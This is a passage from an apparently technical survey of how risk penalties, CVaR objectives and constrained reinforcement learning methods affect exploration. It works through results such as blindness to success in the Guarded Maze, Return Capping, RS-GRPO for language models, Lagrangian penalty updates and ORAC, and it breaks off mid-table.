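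After the first trip, both robots estimate −2.25 for going on and 0 for waiting. They now prefer to wait, although going on is still the best policy. If they explore with ε = 0.1, they will go on only one step in twenty. After the second trip the two estimates are equal again, and after the third the robots prefer to go on. A robot with neither the shaping nor the lower start never prefers waiting, and it prefers going on after two trips.

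If the shaped robot falls on its first visit to B, the refund raises its estimate for falling from 0 to 2.5, while its estimate for the untried move to the shelf stays at 0. The risk penalty therefore leads the robot to choose falling every time it reaches B, until a random move takes it to the shelf. One success is enough to correct the mistake.

Wiewiora's result requires both agents to have the same experiences and the same step size. They must also choose actions based only on the differences between the estimates within a state, as in greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice. The proof covers Q-learning with a table of estimates, and Wiewiora extends it to related methods such as Sarsa, which learns the value of the agent's actual behavior, including random moves. It does not cover methods that adjust the policy directly, such as the one Malegaonkar and colleagues used in MysteryPath, where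 exploration collapsed under a penalty that an agent who knew the path would never have incurred. The potential must also stay fixed. A potential that changes during training can still preserve the best policy, but it no longer amounts to a simple change of starting values (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). This condition matters when the risk signal comes from a predictor that the designer keeps retraining.

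### Why lower starting values are a problem

Wiewiora warned that an agent whose estimates start below their true values may take exponential time in the number of states and actions to first find a goal. In a deterministic world, an agent that starts with optimistic estimates needs only polynomial time. The potential −λ·risk(s) is never positive, so it can only lower the estimates of an agent that starts at zero.

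Grześ describes a related condition for R-max, a method that builds a model of its world and treats anything it has not tried often enough as leading to a very high return. Earlier researchers argued that shaping preserves this optimism if, for every state s, Φ(s) is at least the best achievable return from s. In the warehouse the best achievable return is positive everywhere, so a risk potential fails the condition in every cell. The designer could meet it by adding a large enough constant to the potential of every state except those where episodes end, which would not change the differences in risk between ordinary states.

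Shaping that meets such a condition can help an optimistic learner. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used as the potential an upper limit on the best achievable return from each state, calculated from recorded behaviour. For a learner that adds a bonus to its estimates of rarely tried actions, they proved a better bound on the reward it loses while learning. The shaping left the best policy unchanged and affected only the learning.

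They also show how a potential taken carelessly from data can mislead. In their example, a walking robot's unstable state has a value of 5.0 and its stable state 5.5. The standard method, applied to recordings of an incompetent walker, gives −23 for the unstable state and −42 for the stable one. Shaping with those numbers penalises the robot by 19 for regaining its balance. The theorem still holds, so regaining its balance is as good a choice as before, but a robot that is still learning has to take the penalty to discover this.

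### The exploration gap

*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* seems at first to contradict all this. In it, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) study agents that explore by adding random noise to whatever currently looks best. They define an exploration gap, which measures how easily such an agent can discover that its current policy π is not the best. In the tabular case, the gap is the largest value, over all alternative policies π′, of

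(return of π′ − return of π) / √c

Here c is the smallest number, at least 1, such that π and π′ each make every move, in every state and at every time step, at most c times as often as the noisy agent does. An excellent alternative that takes ten moves in a row that are unlikely for the noisy agent has a very large c, so it adds little to the gap. At worst, the number of episodes the agent spends on poor policies grows roughly as one over the gap squared.

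Dann and colleagues compare three grids with the same layout and the same best policy but different rewards, and exploration differs between them. In the first, the agent earns a reward only at the goal, and the gap can be as small as ½(ε/A)^(H/2), where A is the number of actions and H is the length of an episode, here 13 steps. In the second, small rewards lie along the best route, one every B steps, and the gap is at least (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2). With four actions, ε = 0.1 and a reward every two steps, these bounds are about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 0.001. In the third, the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, where the agent gets stuck.

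These small rewards were not potential-based, however. Dann and colleagues show that potential-based shaping with zero potential at the start and end does not change the gap. In the tabular case, the gap depends on the rewards only through the policies' returns, which this shaping does not change. They conclude that shaping does not affect the efficiency of ε-greedy exploration and attribute the differences seen in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting values.

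This agrees with Wiewiora's result. The gap measures how hard it is to leave a given policy, not which policies the agent will adopt while learning. In the two-state world, a robot that prefers to wait has the same gap with and without the shaping, but only the shaped robot comes to prefer waiting. A designer will count that as lost exploration, whether the noise or the starting values caused it.

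The result also applies only to agents that recompute their estimates from all their past data before each episode. It leaves out agents that track their own uncertainty, such as the one Li and colleagues studied.

### Lowering every reward

A penalty on every step can make an agent explore more. In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of subtracting the same amount b from every reward. If episodes never end, every return falls by b/(1 − γ), which is 10b at γ = 0.9, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the agent's estimates still start near zero. Each action it tries turns out worse than zero and its estimate falls, so untried actions look better. Subtracting a constant is equivalent to starting with optimistic estimates. Adding a constant does the opposite and makes the agent favor actions it has already tried.

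Sun and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent starts in the upper left corner and earns a reward of 1 only at the lower right. Q-learning learned faster with the lowered reward than with a bonus for rarely visited states. They argue that the same reasoning applies to neural networks, whose estimates also usually start near zero.

Many learned risk predictors will include a flat penalty of this kind. Suppose a predictor gives every ordinary cell a score of 0.3 and the stair cells 0.9. Multiplied by λ, these scores subtract 0.3λ from the reward on every step and another 0.6λ on the stairs. The flat part encourages the robot to try new things, and the extra part keeps it off the stairs. A second predictor with scores of 0 and 0.6 would penalize the stairs by the same extra amount without encouraging the robot to try new things. Experiments with these two predictors could easily lead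 to different conclusions about whether a risk penalty reduces exploration.

A flat penalty of b per step can reward ending an episode early, because the penalties then stop. Suppose a fall down the stairs ends the episode on the third step. The discounted penalties total b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or 2.71b. The ten-step aisle brings a discounted reward of 3.87 but penalties of 6.51b, so once b is above about 1.02, a robot that has found only the aisle gets a higher return by falling down the stairs.

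Müller and Kudenko explain this problem using the theorem. Subtracting b from every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of b/(1 − γ), except that the potential must drop to zero when the episode ends, which Sun and colleagues leave out. With this correction, the penalty on the final step is b/(1 − γ) instead of b. Every route then has a total penalty of 10b, whatever its length, so falling no longer reduces the total. However, the correction can hurt exploration. The large final penalty also applies to reaching the shelf, so early in training the robot may learn to avoid ending the episode at all.

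### How large the potential should be

Müller and Kudenko also looked at the size of the potential. After an agent first tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the starting value of all its estimates. A good potential should make the agent's estimate rise when it reaches the goal and fall when the episode ends anywhere else. This requires

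r_other − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q₀

where r_goal is the reward for reaching the goal and r_other is the reward for any other move. In the warehouse with Q₀ = 0, the potential has to lie between 0 and 10. A risk potential of −5 falls outside that range, which is why the robot in the two-state world learned to fall. Making λ smaller does not help, since the potential in a stair cell stays negative. Raising Q₀ above 50 would.

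Even with a perfect potential, how quickly an agent learns depends on its starting value estimates. Müller and Kudenko used the best achievable return from each state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or +1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 training steps. An agent that starts too low settles on whatever it happens to try first, while one that starts too high has to try every action in every cell. More exploration is therefore not always better, even when it is safe.

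### Penalties large enough to enforce safety

An ordinary penalty can change the best policy, so the designer has to decide how large it should be. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) consider tasks with failure states that the agent must never enter. They prove that some finite penalty, and every larger one, makes the best policy avoid failure from every state where it can be avoided, while earning as much as any safe policy can. In the warehouse, the side passage is the best route at λ = 2 and remains so at λ = 5,000.

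Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty λ may in practice lead to poor exploration or numerical trouble. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but often nobody can calculate it.

Exploration can suffer when a robot learns by Sarsa. With ε = 0.1 and four possible moves, the robot has a 2.5% chance of stepping onto the stairs by accident each time it passes the cell in front of them, where the side passage opens. After discounting, this lowers the passage's expected return by about 0.0225λ. If we ignore the robot's other random moves, it will estimate a lower return for the passage than for the long aisle once λ is above about 90. It will then avoid the passage for as long as it explores, even though the passage would still be the best route if the robot stopped making random moves.

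Designers often keep an agent exploring by rewarding randomness itself. Under entropy regularisation, the agent maximises

expected return + τ × policy entropy − λ × risk

where the temperature τ sets how much randomness is worth, and all three terms are discounted sums over the episode. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty then gives exactly the best safe policy, because the agent always keeps some probability of every action, including the fatal ones. A sufficiently large penalty does come as close as the designer likes. Above some finite penalty, the agent's most likely action in each state is also safe, so a designer who switches off the randomness after training gets a safe policy.

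Any fixed penalty will fail to keep the agent safe if the temperature τ is high enough, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature. If two actions are equally good except that one carries a penalty of λ = 5, the agent picks the penalized one 0.7% of the time at τ = 1 and 27% of the time at τ = 5.

Rewarding randomness does not guarantee wide coverage either. Near a cliff, a safe agent has fewer actions to choose from, so it earns less reward for randomness there and tends to stay away. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. At higher temperatures, some trained agents hopped forward as intended, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy. This shows that an agent with a strong incentive to act randomly can still learn to stay in one place, though it is not direct evidence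 about exploration because it concerns the policy after training.

| Learner | Form of penalty | Effect on the best policy | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table, ε-greedy or softmax | Potential-based, zero where episodes end | None | Same as starting with lower estimates in risky states; the ε-greedy exploration gap is unchanged |
| Optimistic learner such as R-max | Potential-based, zero where episodes end | None | The known condition for keeping optimism fails unless the designer raises the potential |
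| Q-learning with estimates starting near zero | Same charge on every step, episodes never end | None | Increases, because untried actions look better |
| Q-learning with estimates starting near zero | Same charge on every step, episodes can end early | May favour ending early | Increases at first, but the agent may learn to cut episodes short |
| Sarsa with ε-greedy choice | Ordinary penalty on risky states | Becomes the best safe policy once λ is large enough | A very large λ also keeps the agent away from safe states next to risky ones |
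| Entropy-regularised learner | Ordinary penalty on failure | Approaches the best safe policy as λ grows | Actions stay random, but the agent may keep away from places with few safe actions |

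## Objectives that weight the worst outcomes

A designer may not know which steps are dangerous but still want to avoid episodes that end badly. A common objective for this is CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Suppose the warehouse robot falls on 2% of its trips past the staircase, for a return of 0, and gets 7.29 on the rest. Its average is 7.14, the highest of the three routes. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of episodes are the 2% with falls and another 3% that return 7.29, so

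CVaR = (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 7.29) / 0.05 = 4.37

The side passage returns 5.90 every time, so its CVaR is 5.90 and it becomes the best route.

CVaR amounts to a penalty on bad episodes, whereas the penalties discussed so far mostly applied to single steps. It equals the largest value, over all thresholds k, of

k − (1/α) × average of max(k − R, 0)

where R is the return. For the staircase the best threshold is 7.29, which again gives 4.37. With α = 0.05, the objective subtracts 20 times any shortfall below k, and a return above k earns nothing extra. An agent trained this way therefore has little reason to repeat an unusually good episode.

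### Training on the worst episodes

The standard training method is the CVaR policy gradient. The agent collects N episodes with its current policy, sorts them by return, keeps the worst αN and updates its policy on those alone. Let q be the highest return among the episodes it keeps. Each of these episodes then changes the policy in proportion to

(R − q) / (αN)

where a positive number would make the episode's actions more likely and a negative number makes them less likely. R − q is never positive, so the agent learns only by moving away from its worst episodes.

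With N = 100 and α = 0.05, a beginner robot in the warehouse might find the side passage by chance in three episodes, which return 5.90, and run out of time in the other 97, which return 0. The five episodes it keeps all come from the 97. Their highest return is 0, so R − q is 0 for each of them and the policy does not change. An ordinary policy gradient would have made the moves in the three successful episodes more likely.

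Even 95 successes would change nothing, because the five failures would fill the worst 5%. With 96 successes, the fifth-worst episode is a success, so q rises to 5.90 and the robot learns to avoid what it did in the four failures.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success" and prove when it stops learning altogether. They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. The beginner robot has a 0.97-tail barrier. If β is larger than α, small changes to the policy have no effect on its CVaR, and the policy is stuck on a plateau. The probability that the agent escapes within n updates is at most

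n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

With a million updates of 400 episodes each, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, this is less than one in ten million.

The result requires exact ties among the bad episodes, which are common when rewards are discrete, for instance when every failed attempt runs to the same time limit. If the bad episodes differ, the agent can still learn to avoid the worst of them, even though it never trains on the best. The result also requires a fairly large batch. With 20 episodes per update, α = 0.1 and β = 0.25, a batch contains fewer than two failures about once in 40 updates, which is enough for the policy to start changing again.

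### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an 8-by-8 maze. The agent earns 16 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a guarded zone. In 20% of episodes a guard is present and deducts a random amount, which averages 32. The average loss from crossing is therefore 6.4, less than the loss from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips along the short path, the guard deducts about 76 on average, so the long path has the better CVaR.

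An agent that wanders and reaches neither the guard nor the target gets −32. That is much worse than taking the long path, but better than the CVaR of the short path, which is below −60. An agent that has learned to avoid the guard can therefore end up wandering instead of taking the long path.

The agent trained for 250 updates of 400 episodes each. With α = 0.05, it kept only the worst 20 episodes per update. At the start, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the long path's share rose to as much as 50% around the 15th update, but none of the long-path episodes was among the worst 5%. In the 30th batch, about 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and returned exactly −32. In most updates the gradient was zero, and the agent never learned to take the long path.

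According to Greenberg and colleagues, two obvious remedies also fail. Starting from a policy trained on the average return only encourages the short path, and larger batches make an escape less likely under the paper's bound.

They found milder versions of the same failure in two other tasks. In a driving game with α = 0.01, the agent trained with the CVaR policy gradient stayed too far behind the car ahead, and its CVaR was worse than that of an agent trained on the average return. In a server-allocation task, the CVaR policy gradient agent ran eight servers at all times, while a better risk-averse agent ran five and added more when demand peaked.

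### Good episodes that are missing and good episodes that go unused

An agent can fail to learn a good solution because it never collects episodes that contain it, or because it collects them but leaves them out of the update. Only the first is a loss of exploration in the strict sense. The frozen agents in MysteryPath failed to collect such episodes because they stopped stepping onto unfamiliar tiles. The agent in the Guarded Maze was still collecting them at its 15th update, when up to half of its episodes followed the path its designers wanted, so a count of what it had tried would have shown healthy exploration.

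Nothing in the updates favoured the long path, and within about 15 more updates its share of episodes fell from as much as half to roughly a tenth or less. An experimenter who looked only at later episodes would see an agent that rarely tries the long path and might conclude that it had explored poorly from the start. Greenberg and colleagues could identify the real cause because they recorded both how many episodes took the long path and how much weight those episodes had in the update.

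The distinction affects which remedy to choose. This agent needed a different update. Collecting more successes would hardly have helped, because they have no effect until they make up more than 95% of the batch.

### Bringing good episodes back into the update

Greenberg and colleagues start training with α at 1, so that every episode counts, and lower it steadily until it reaches its target after 80% of the updates. They call this soft risk. In the maze, α is still about 0.53 at the 100th update, so the agent trains on roughly the worse half of its episodes.

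With soft risk alone, the agent learned the short path, because training on all episodes maximises the average return. The researchers therefore combined soft risk with cross-entropy sampling, which identifies the conditions that lead to low returns and makes them more frequent in training. In the maze, the sampler increased the guard's frequency and the size of the payments, so the agent could learn from its successes while still experiencing the short path's bad outcomes. With cross-entropy sampling alone, the agent still failed to learn from its successes, and it learned the long path only when the two methods were combined. In the driving game, the combination also reduced the CVaR cost by 28%.

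The method requires the designer to control the training conditions. A designer can set the guard's behaviour in a simulator, but usually cannot control the traffic on a real road.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid this requirement by building the policy from two parts:

π(a|s) = w(s) · π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) · πⁿ(a|s)

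Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy that maximises average return, π′ is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is the weight on the adjustable part in state s. The agent can train πⁿ on every episode it has collected, so it no longer discards the successful ones. Learning from these successes also raises the mixture's returns and breaks up the flat tail. The mixture suits tasks where caution matters in only a few states. In a version of the maze, the cautious agent mainly had to change its first moves and could then follow the risk-neutral policy to the target.

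However, Luo and colleagues gave the agent the optimal risk-neutral policy in that maze, so the result shows that it could adjust a known route, but not that it could find one. Their tests on simulated robots are better evidence because the agent learned the risk-neutral policy, πⁿ, during training. In two tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, agents trained with the plain CVaR policy gradient stayed close to the starting point, while those trained with the mixture moved away in the direction without noisy rewards.

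*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the episodes but counts any return above a cap C as C, so the agent maximises the average of min(R, C). With a cap of 3, each of the beginner robot's three successes counts as 3 and each of its 97 failures as 0, so the successes are again better than average and the robot learns from them.

They prove that this has the same best policy as CVaR if C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, which is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. In the warehouse, that quantile is 5.90. With C set to 5.90, the capped average is 5.90 for the passage and 0.98 × 5.90, or 5.78, for the staircase, so the robot prefers the passage. If the cap is above about 6.02, the robot prefers the staircase. If it is 3, the passage and the long aisle have the same capped average.

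A designer rarely knows the right cap, so the method estimates it from the agent's recent returns and keeps it above a fixed minimum. Mead and colleagues tested this in a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which the agent lost 1 unit of reward at every step of the episode, so wandering was no longer better than the short path.

| Method, six seeds each | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Did not learn to reach the target |
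|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR with proximal policy optimisation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum cap had a large effect on exploration. In both mazes tested, setting it to the theoretically correct value gave the worst results. They suggest that with a high cap the agent soon settled on the short path, which is simpler to learn, and stopped exploring before it found the long one. With a low cap, path length did not matter at first, so the agent had time to find both. A cap that makes the final objective correct can therefore be a poor choice for the start of training.

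*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. The method maximises a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. The two terms are equal, so the objective does not change, but the agent can estimate the quantiles from every step of every episode. Good episodes therefore influence the policy through the quantile term. Whether the method always converges is an open question.

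The experiments compared the new method with earlier ones on a maze, a lunar lander and an inverted pendulum, with ten seeds each. In the lander task, landing on the right earned a noisy extra reward, so a cautious agent should land on the left. Only the new method came close to always landing there. In the maze, it quickly settled on the long path, while Return Capping earned high returns but did not choose the long path on every seed.

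This seems to conflict with the six out of six in the earlier experiment, but it doesn't show that Return Capping with a low starting cap would have done worse. Luo and Delage set the cap using the correct quantile, the setting that Mead and colleagues had found to work badly in mazes. Luo and Delage also used a simpler learning algorithm and only 20 episodes per update.

The mixture policy also works in some cases and fails in others. When Mead and colleagues changed the lander task so that landing on the right was clearly better on average, the mixture learned to land on the right, because its risk-neutral part worked against its cautious part. All of these repairs let the agent learn from success by making training less risk-averse in some respect, so the agent can get stuck on the risky solution instead.

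### Seeking risk in language-model training

Researchers have also used objectives of this kind in the opposite direction, to make language models explore more. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, worked on mathematics problems where a program checks the final answer. They report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Extra attempts don't help a model that always produces the same solution, so a high pass@k requires some variety.

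Ordinary training can reduce this variety without any risk penalty. GRPO, a common method, samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average pass@1 from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%. Because an unpenalised model may itself have lost variety, matching it does not show that a penalised model still explores fully.

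Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward with

(1/β) · log(average of e^(βr))

where r is the reward for an attempt. As β approaches 0, this becomes the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward among the possible attempts, and as β becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest. In their method, RS-GRPO, each attempt then has the weight

(1/β) · (e^(βr) / (average of e^(βr) in the group) − 1)

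in the update. The following weights come from putting groups of 16 attempts into this formula, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Group of 16 attempts | β = −2 | β near 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct: weight of the correct attempt | 0.43 | 0.94 | 2.14 |
| 15 correct: weight of the wrong attempt | −2.14 | −0.94 | −0.43 |

A positive β makes a rare success on a hard problem count for more, and a rare failure on an easy problem count for less. The weights in a group add up to zero, so when answers are only right or wrong, β changes how much each problem matters but not what the model learns from it.

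With graded rewards, β can also change which solution the model learns. In a test with 100 actions, Jiang and colleagues started the policy close to an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1.0. The policy stayed at 0.6 unless β was at least 4, when it found the best action. They also prove that beyond some point a larger β slows learning.

They then trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives three of the models' average scores, in percent, over six sets of competition problems. They trained the 7B model on several datasets, and its scores here are from training on DeepMath-103K.

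| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, before training | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.4 | 21.3 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 26.6 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by 3 to 5 points, and pass@1 stayed level or improved. Two other methods that target pass@k directly scored higher on pass@32 for the 7B model, at 51.0% and 49.8%, but slightly lower than GRPO on pass@1. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, RS-GRPO beat GRPO but fell below the original model when k was large.

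Pass@k measures the variety of a trained model's answers. The training records come closer to measuring exploration, meaning what the model tried during training. With a larger β, the models solved a larger share of the training problems at some point, although their average reward rose more slowly.

None of this shows that risk-averse training reduces exploration. Jiang and colleagues varied β across 0, 2, 4 and 8 on two of the language models, and they used no negative value in their test with 100 actions either. The formula suggests that a negative β would shift training towards problems the model can already solve. But a single success would still keep some weight, whereas the CVaR policy gradient would drop it completely.

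"Risk" also means something narrower here than in a safety penalty, because the only bad outcome is a wrong answer. A developer could use a positive β for the task reward and still subtract a penalty for harmful behaviour.

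## Methods meant to keep exploration under a risk penalty

A designer who needs a risk penalty can change other parts of training, such as when the penalty takes effect, what the agent observes, how it picks actions while learning, or what else earns it reward. Researchers have tried all of these, but most recorded only returns and costs, not what their agents explored.

### Changing the penalty weight during training

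The robot at the crossing gave up because λ was too high while it was still a novice. Instead of fixing λ, a designer can set a limit d on the cost per episode and adjust λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J − d))

Here J is the agent's recent average cost per episode and K sets how fast λ changes. Many algorithms use this Lagrange multiplier update to enforce a constraint, so in practice a constraint is often a penalty whose weight keeps changing.

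The rule lets an agent that has stopped exploring start again. A robot that has stopped crossing has J = 0, so λ falls by K·d each round until crossing looks worthwhile again. If the limit d is zero, λ never falls.

The starting value of λ can greatly affect how long practice takes. In one example, the softmax robot from the crossing starts with an even chance of crossing and follows the average update after every episode, with a limit of 0.1 hazards per episode and K = 0.01. If λ starts at 0, the robot completes its 200 practice attempts in roughly 1,200 episodes. If λ starts at 1, the robot's probability of crossing drops below 1% before λ has come down, then recovers so slowly that the 200 attempts take more than 10,000 episodes.

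In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) varied the starting multiplier of one algorithm on simulated robots. A higher value led to fewer failures during training and a lower final return. They attributed this to reduced exploration, but they plotted only failures and returns.

The multiplier update also tends to overshoot. It adds up past violations, so λ is still rising when the cost has begun to fall, and both can oscillate throughout training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering:

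λ = max(0, K_P · (J − d) + K_I · (running sum of J − d) + K_D · (latest rise in J))

Using only the middle term gives the old rule. The K_P term reacts at once to the current violation, and the K_D term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. On simulated robots, adding the K_P term removed most of the oscillation, while returns stayed high over a wide range of settings.

Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation, but high values lowered returns and, in one task, made λ jump between extremes from round to round. Stooke and colleagues divide each policy update by 1 + λ, so at λ = 9 the task reward has only a tenth of its usual influence. The lower returns may therefore come from interrupted learning rather than reduced exploration. They measured only returns and costs, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

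In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) adjusted a penalty that affects exploration more directly. Their agent plans with a learned model of its environment and adds κ·u to the predicted cost of each action, where u is the model's uncertainty. On a small grid, u is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The added cost is therefore κ after one try and κ/10 after 100. Exploration bonuses often have the same form with the opposite sign, so this is in effect a penalty on exploring.

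The scale κ follows the same kind of rule as λ and falls when the true cost is below the limit. In 100 randomly generated grids, the adaptive agent came close to the best achievable return and never adopted a policy that broke the limit. With κ = 0, the agent also reached the best return but had the most violations. Fixed positive values of κ gave lower returns and still allowed violations. In two harder tasks, a running robot and a racing game, a fixed κ of 10 often prevented the agent from learning the task at all. Ma and colleagues say that a large κ discourages exploration, which is plausible given the form of the penalty, but they too measured only returns, costs and violations.

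### Telling the agent how close the danger is

Mani and colleagues argue that heavy penalties early in training trap agents in poor policies. An agent that has met a few hazards overestimates the risk everywhere and stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct the mistake. They connect this to "primacy bias", the tendency of a neural network to overfit its earliest experience.

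This method gives the agent more information without changing the reward or the penalty. After each episode, it labels every state the agent visited with the number of actions the agent then took before entering an unsafe state. If the agent never entered one, the label is a maximum, either 40 or 80 actions. A second network learns to predict these labels from the state. It outputs a probability for each range of four actions, such as a 70% chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state in one to four actions. The agent receives these 10 or 20 probabilities together with its usual observation.

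With this information, an agent that runs into a hazard can learn that states close to danger have low value without also lowering the value of states far from it. The second network trains on recent experience from several versions of the policy. This worked better than training it only on experience from the current policy, which covers less of the environment.

They illustrated the trap on a small grid called Island Navigation, where the agent has to reach a goal and stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. One agent saw only an image of the grid, while the other also received its true distance from the nearest water. Both explored at first, but the agent without the distance soon assigned low values to every state and went back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. The other agent kept visiting more of the grid and learned to reach the goal.

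These visit counts are direct evidence that safety information can keep a penalised agent exploring. But the agent was given the true distance, whereas the actual method must learn its estimates from hazards the agent has already hit. Both agents also trained with the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much an unpenalised agent would have explored.

Primacy bias, or overfitting to early experience, is a less certain explanation. A known remedy is to reset the agent's network during training, but when Mani and colleagues tried this, failures rose and performance did not improve much. If primacy bias were the main cause, resetting should have helped more. Perhaps the reset agent ran into the same penalties again.

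They tested the learned version on a robot hand that turns a pen, a driving simulator and two navigation tasks, with five seeds each. Adding it to constrained policy optimization (CPO), a common constraint method, raised the average return on the pen task from 4,154 to 7,176 and cut the number of pens dropped during training from 6,667 to 4,797. In the driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, though with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

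These gains could come from better exploration or from easier perception, since knowing the distance to danger helps with steering even after exploration has ended. On one navigation task, the method raised the robot's return from 6.5 to 11.6 with lidar and from 2.5 to 8.1 with only camera images. The relative gain was much larger with camera images, where hazards were harder to see, so the perception explanation is hard to dismiss.

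### Optimism about reward and cost

An agent can also keep the same penalty but choose its training actions differently. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, which extends Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC). WCSAC limits the CVaR of the cost, here the average cost over the fraction of outcomes with the highest cost. ORAC adds a separate policy that the agent uses only to collect experience.

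Several networks estimate the reward and cost of each action. They tend to disagree about actions the agent has rarely tried, and ORAC resolves the disagreement in the action's favour:

optimistic reward = average estimate + β_R × standard deviation

optimistic cost = average estimate − β_C × standard deviation

For the cost, ORAC lowers each quantile in this way and then averages the worst ones. It scores an action as its optimistic reward minus a weight times its optimistic cost. The weight is λ plus the cost minus the limit, or zero if that is negative.

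Suppose an agent has a familiar action and an unfamiliar one, and two networks estimate each quantity. Let λ be 3 and the cost limit 5. The familiar action, which the policy currently prefers, costs 4, so the weight is 3 − (5 − 4) = 2. With β_R = 3 and β_C = 2, the values that ORAC uses in its maze experiment, the scores are:

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Two estimates of the reward | 5 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
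| Two estimates of the cost | 4 and 4 | 4 and 8 |
| Score from the averages | 5 − 2 × 4 = −3 | 4 − 2 × 6 = −8 |
| Optimistic reward | 5 | 4 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| Optimistic cost | 4 | 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Optimistic score | 5 − 2 × 4 = −3 | 7 − 2 × 2 = 3 |

The averages favour the familiar action, but ORAC chooses the unfamiliar one. If that action turns out to have a cost of 8 and a reward of 4, the networks' estimates converge, its score drops to −12 and the agent returns to the familiar action. ORAC doesn't help when the networks happen to give similar estimates for an action the agent has never tried. In the real tasks, actions are continuous quantities such as a steering force, so ORAC shifts the policy's usual action towards a higher score. It limits the size of the shift and reduces it to zero over training.

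ORAC lowers the cost of an uncertain action, whereas Ma and colleagues raise it. The drawback is that the ORAC agent deliberately tries actions that may be dangerous. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC is meant to produce a safe policy after training and does not guarantee safe exploration.

ORAC and WCSAC were tested on a version of the Guarded Maze with ten seeds per setting. Crossing the guarded zone costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 otherwise, while the long path always costs 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, WCSAC ended on the long path in 6 runs and ORAC in all 10. With a guard in 10% of episodes, WCSAC did so in 3 runs and ORAC in 8. A small reward was placed in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long path, so ORAC did not find it entirely by its own exploration.

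McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC found the long path sooner at the 15% setting, after an average of 230,000 steps compared with 308,000 for WCSAC, but they counted each failed run as 500,000 steps. Without its four failures, WCSAC averaged 180,000 steps, so its successful runs were faster than ORAC's. At the 10% setting, ORAC was faster even among successful runs, at about 204,000 steps compared with 250,000. ORAC's advantage in speed is therefore less clear than its lower failure rate.

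McCarthy and colleagues say WCSAC got stuck because it overestimated the long path's cost and therefore explored conservatively. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not report how often either agent tried the long path during training. Blindness to success, the problem soft risk was designed to fix, was probably not the cause, since WCSAC is averse only to high costs and still learns about reward from all its experience.

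Their other tests used CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy and has to prepare for power cuts, and two navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark.

| Task and cost limit | Outcomes counted in the CVaR | Return, WCSAC | Return, ORAC | CVaR of cost, WCSAC | CVaR of cost, ORAC |
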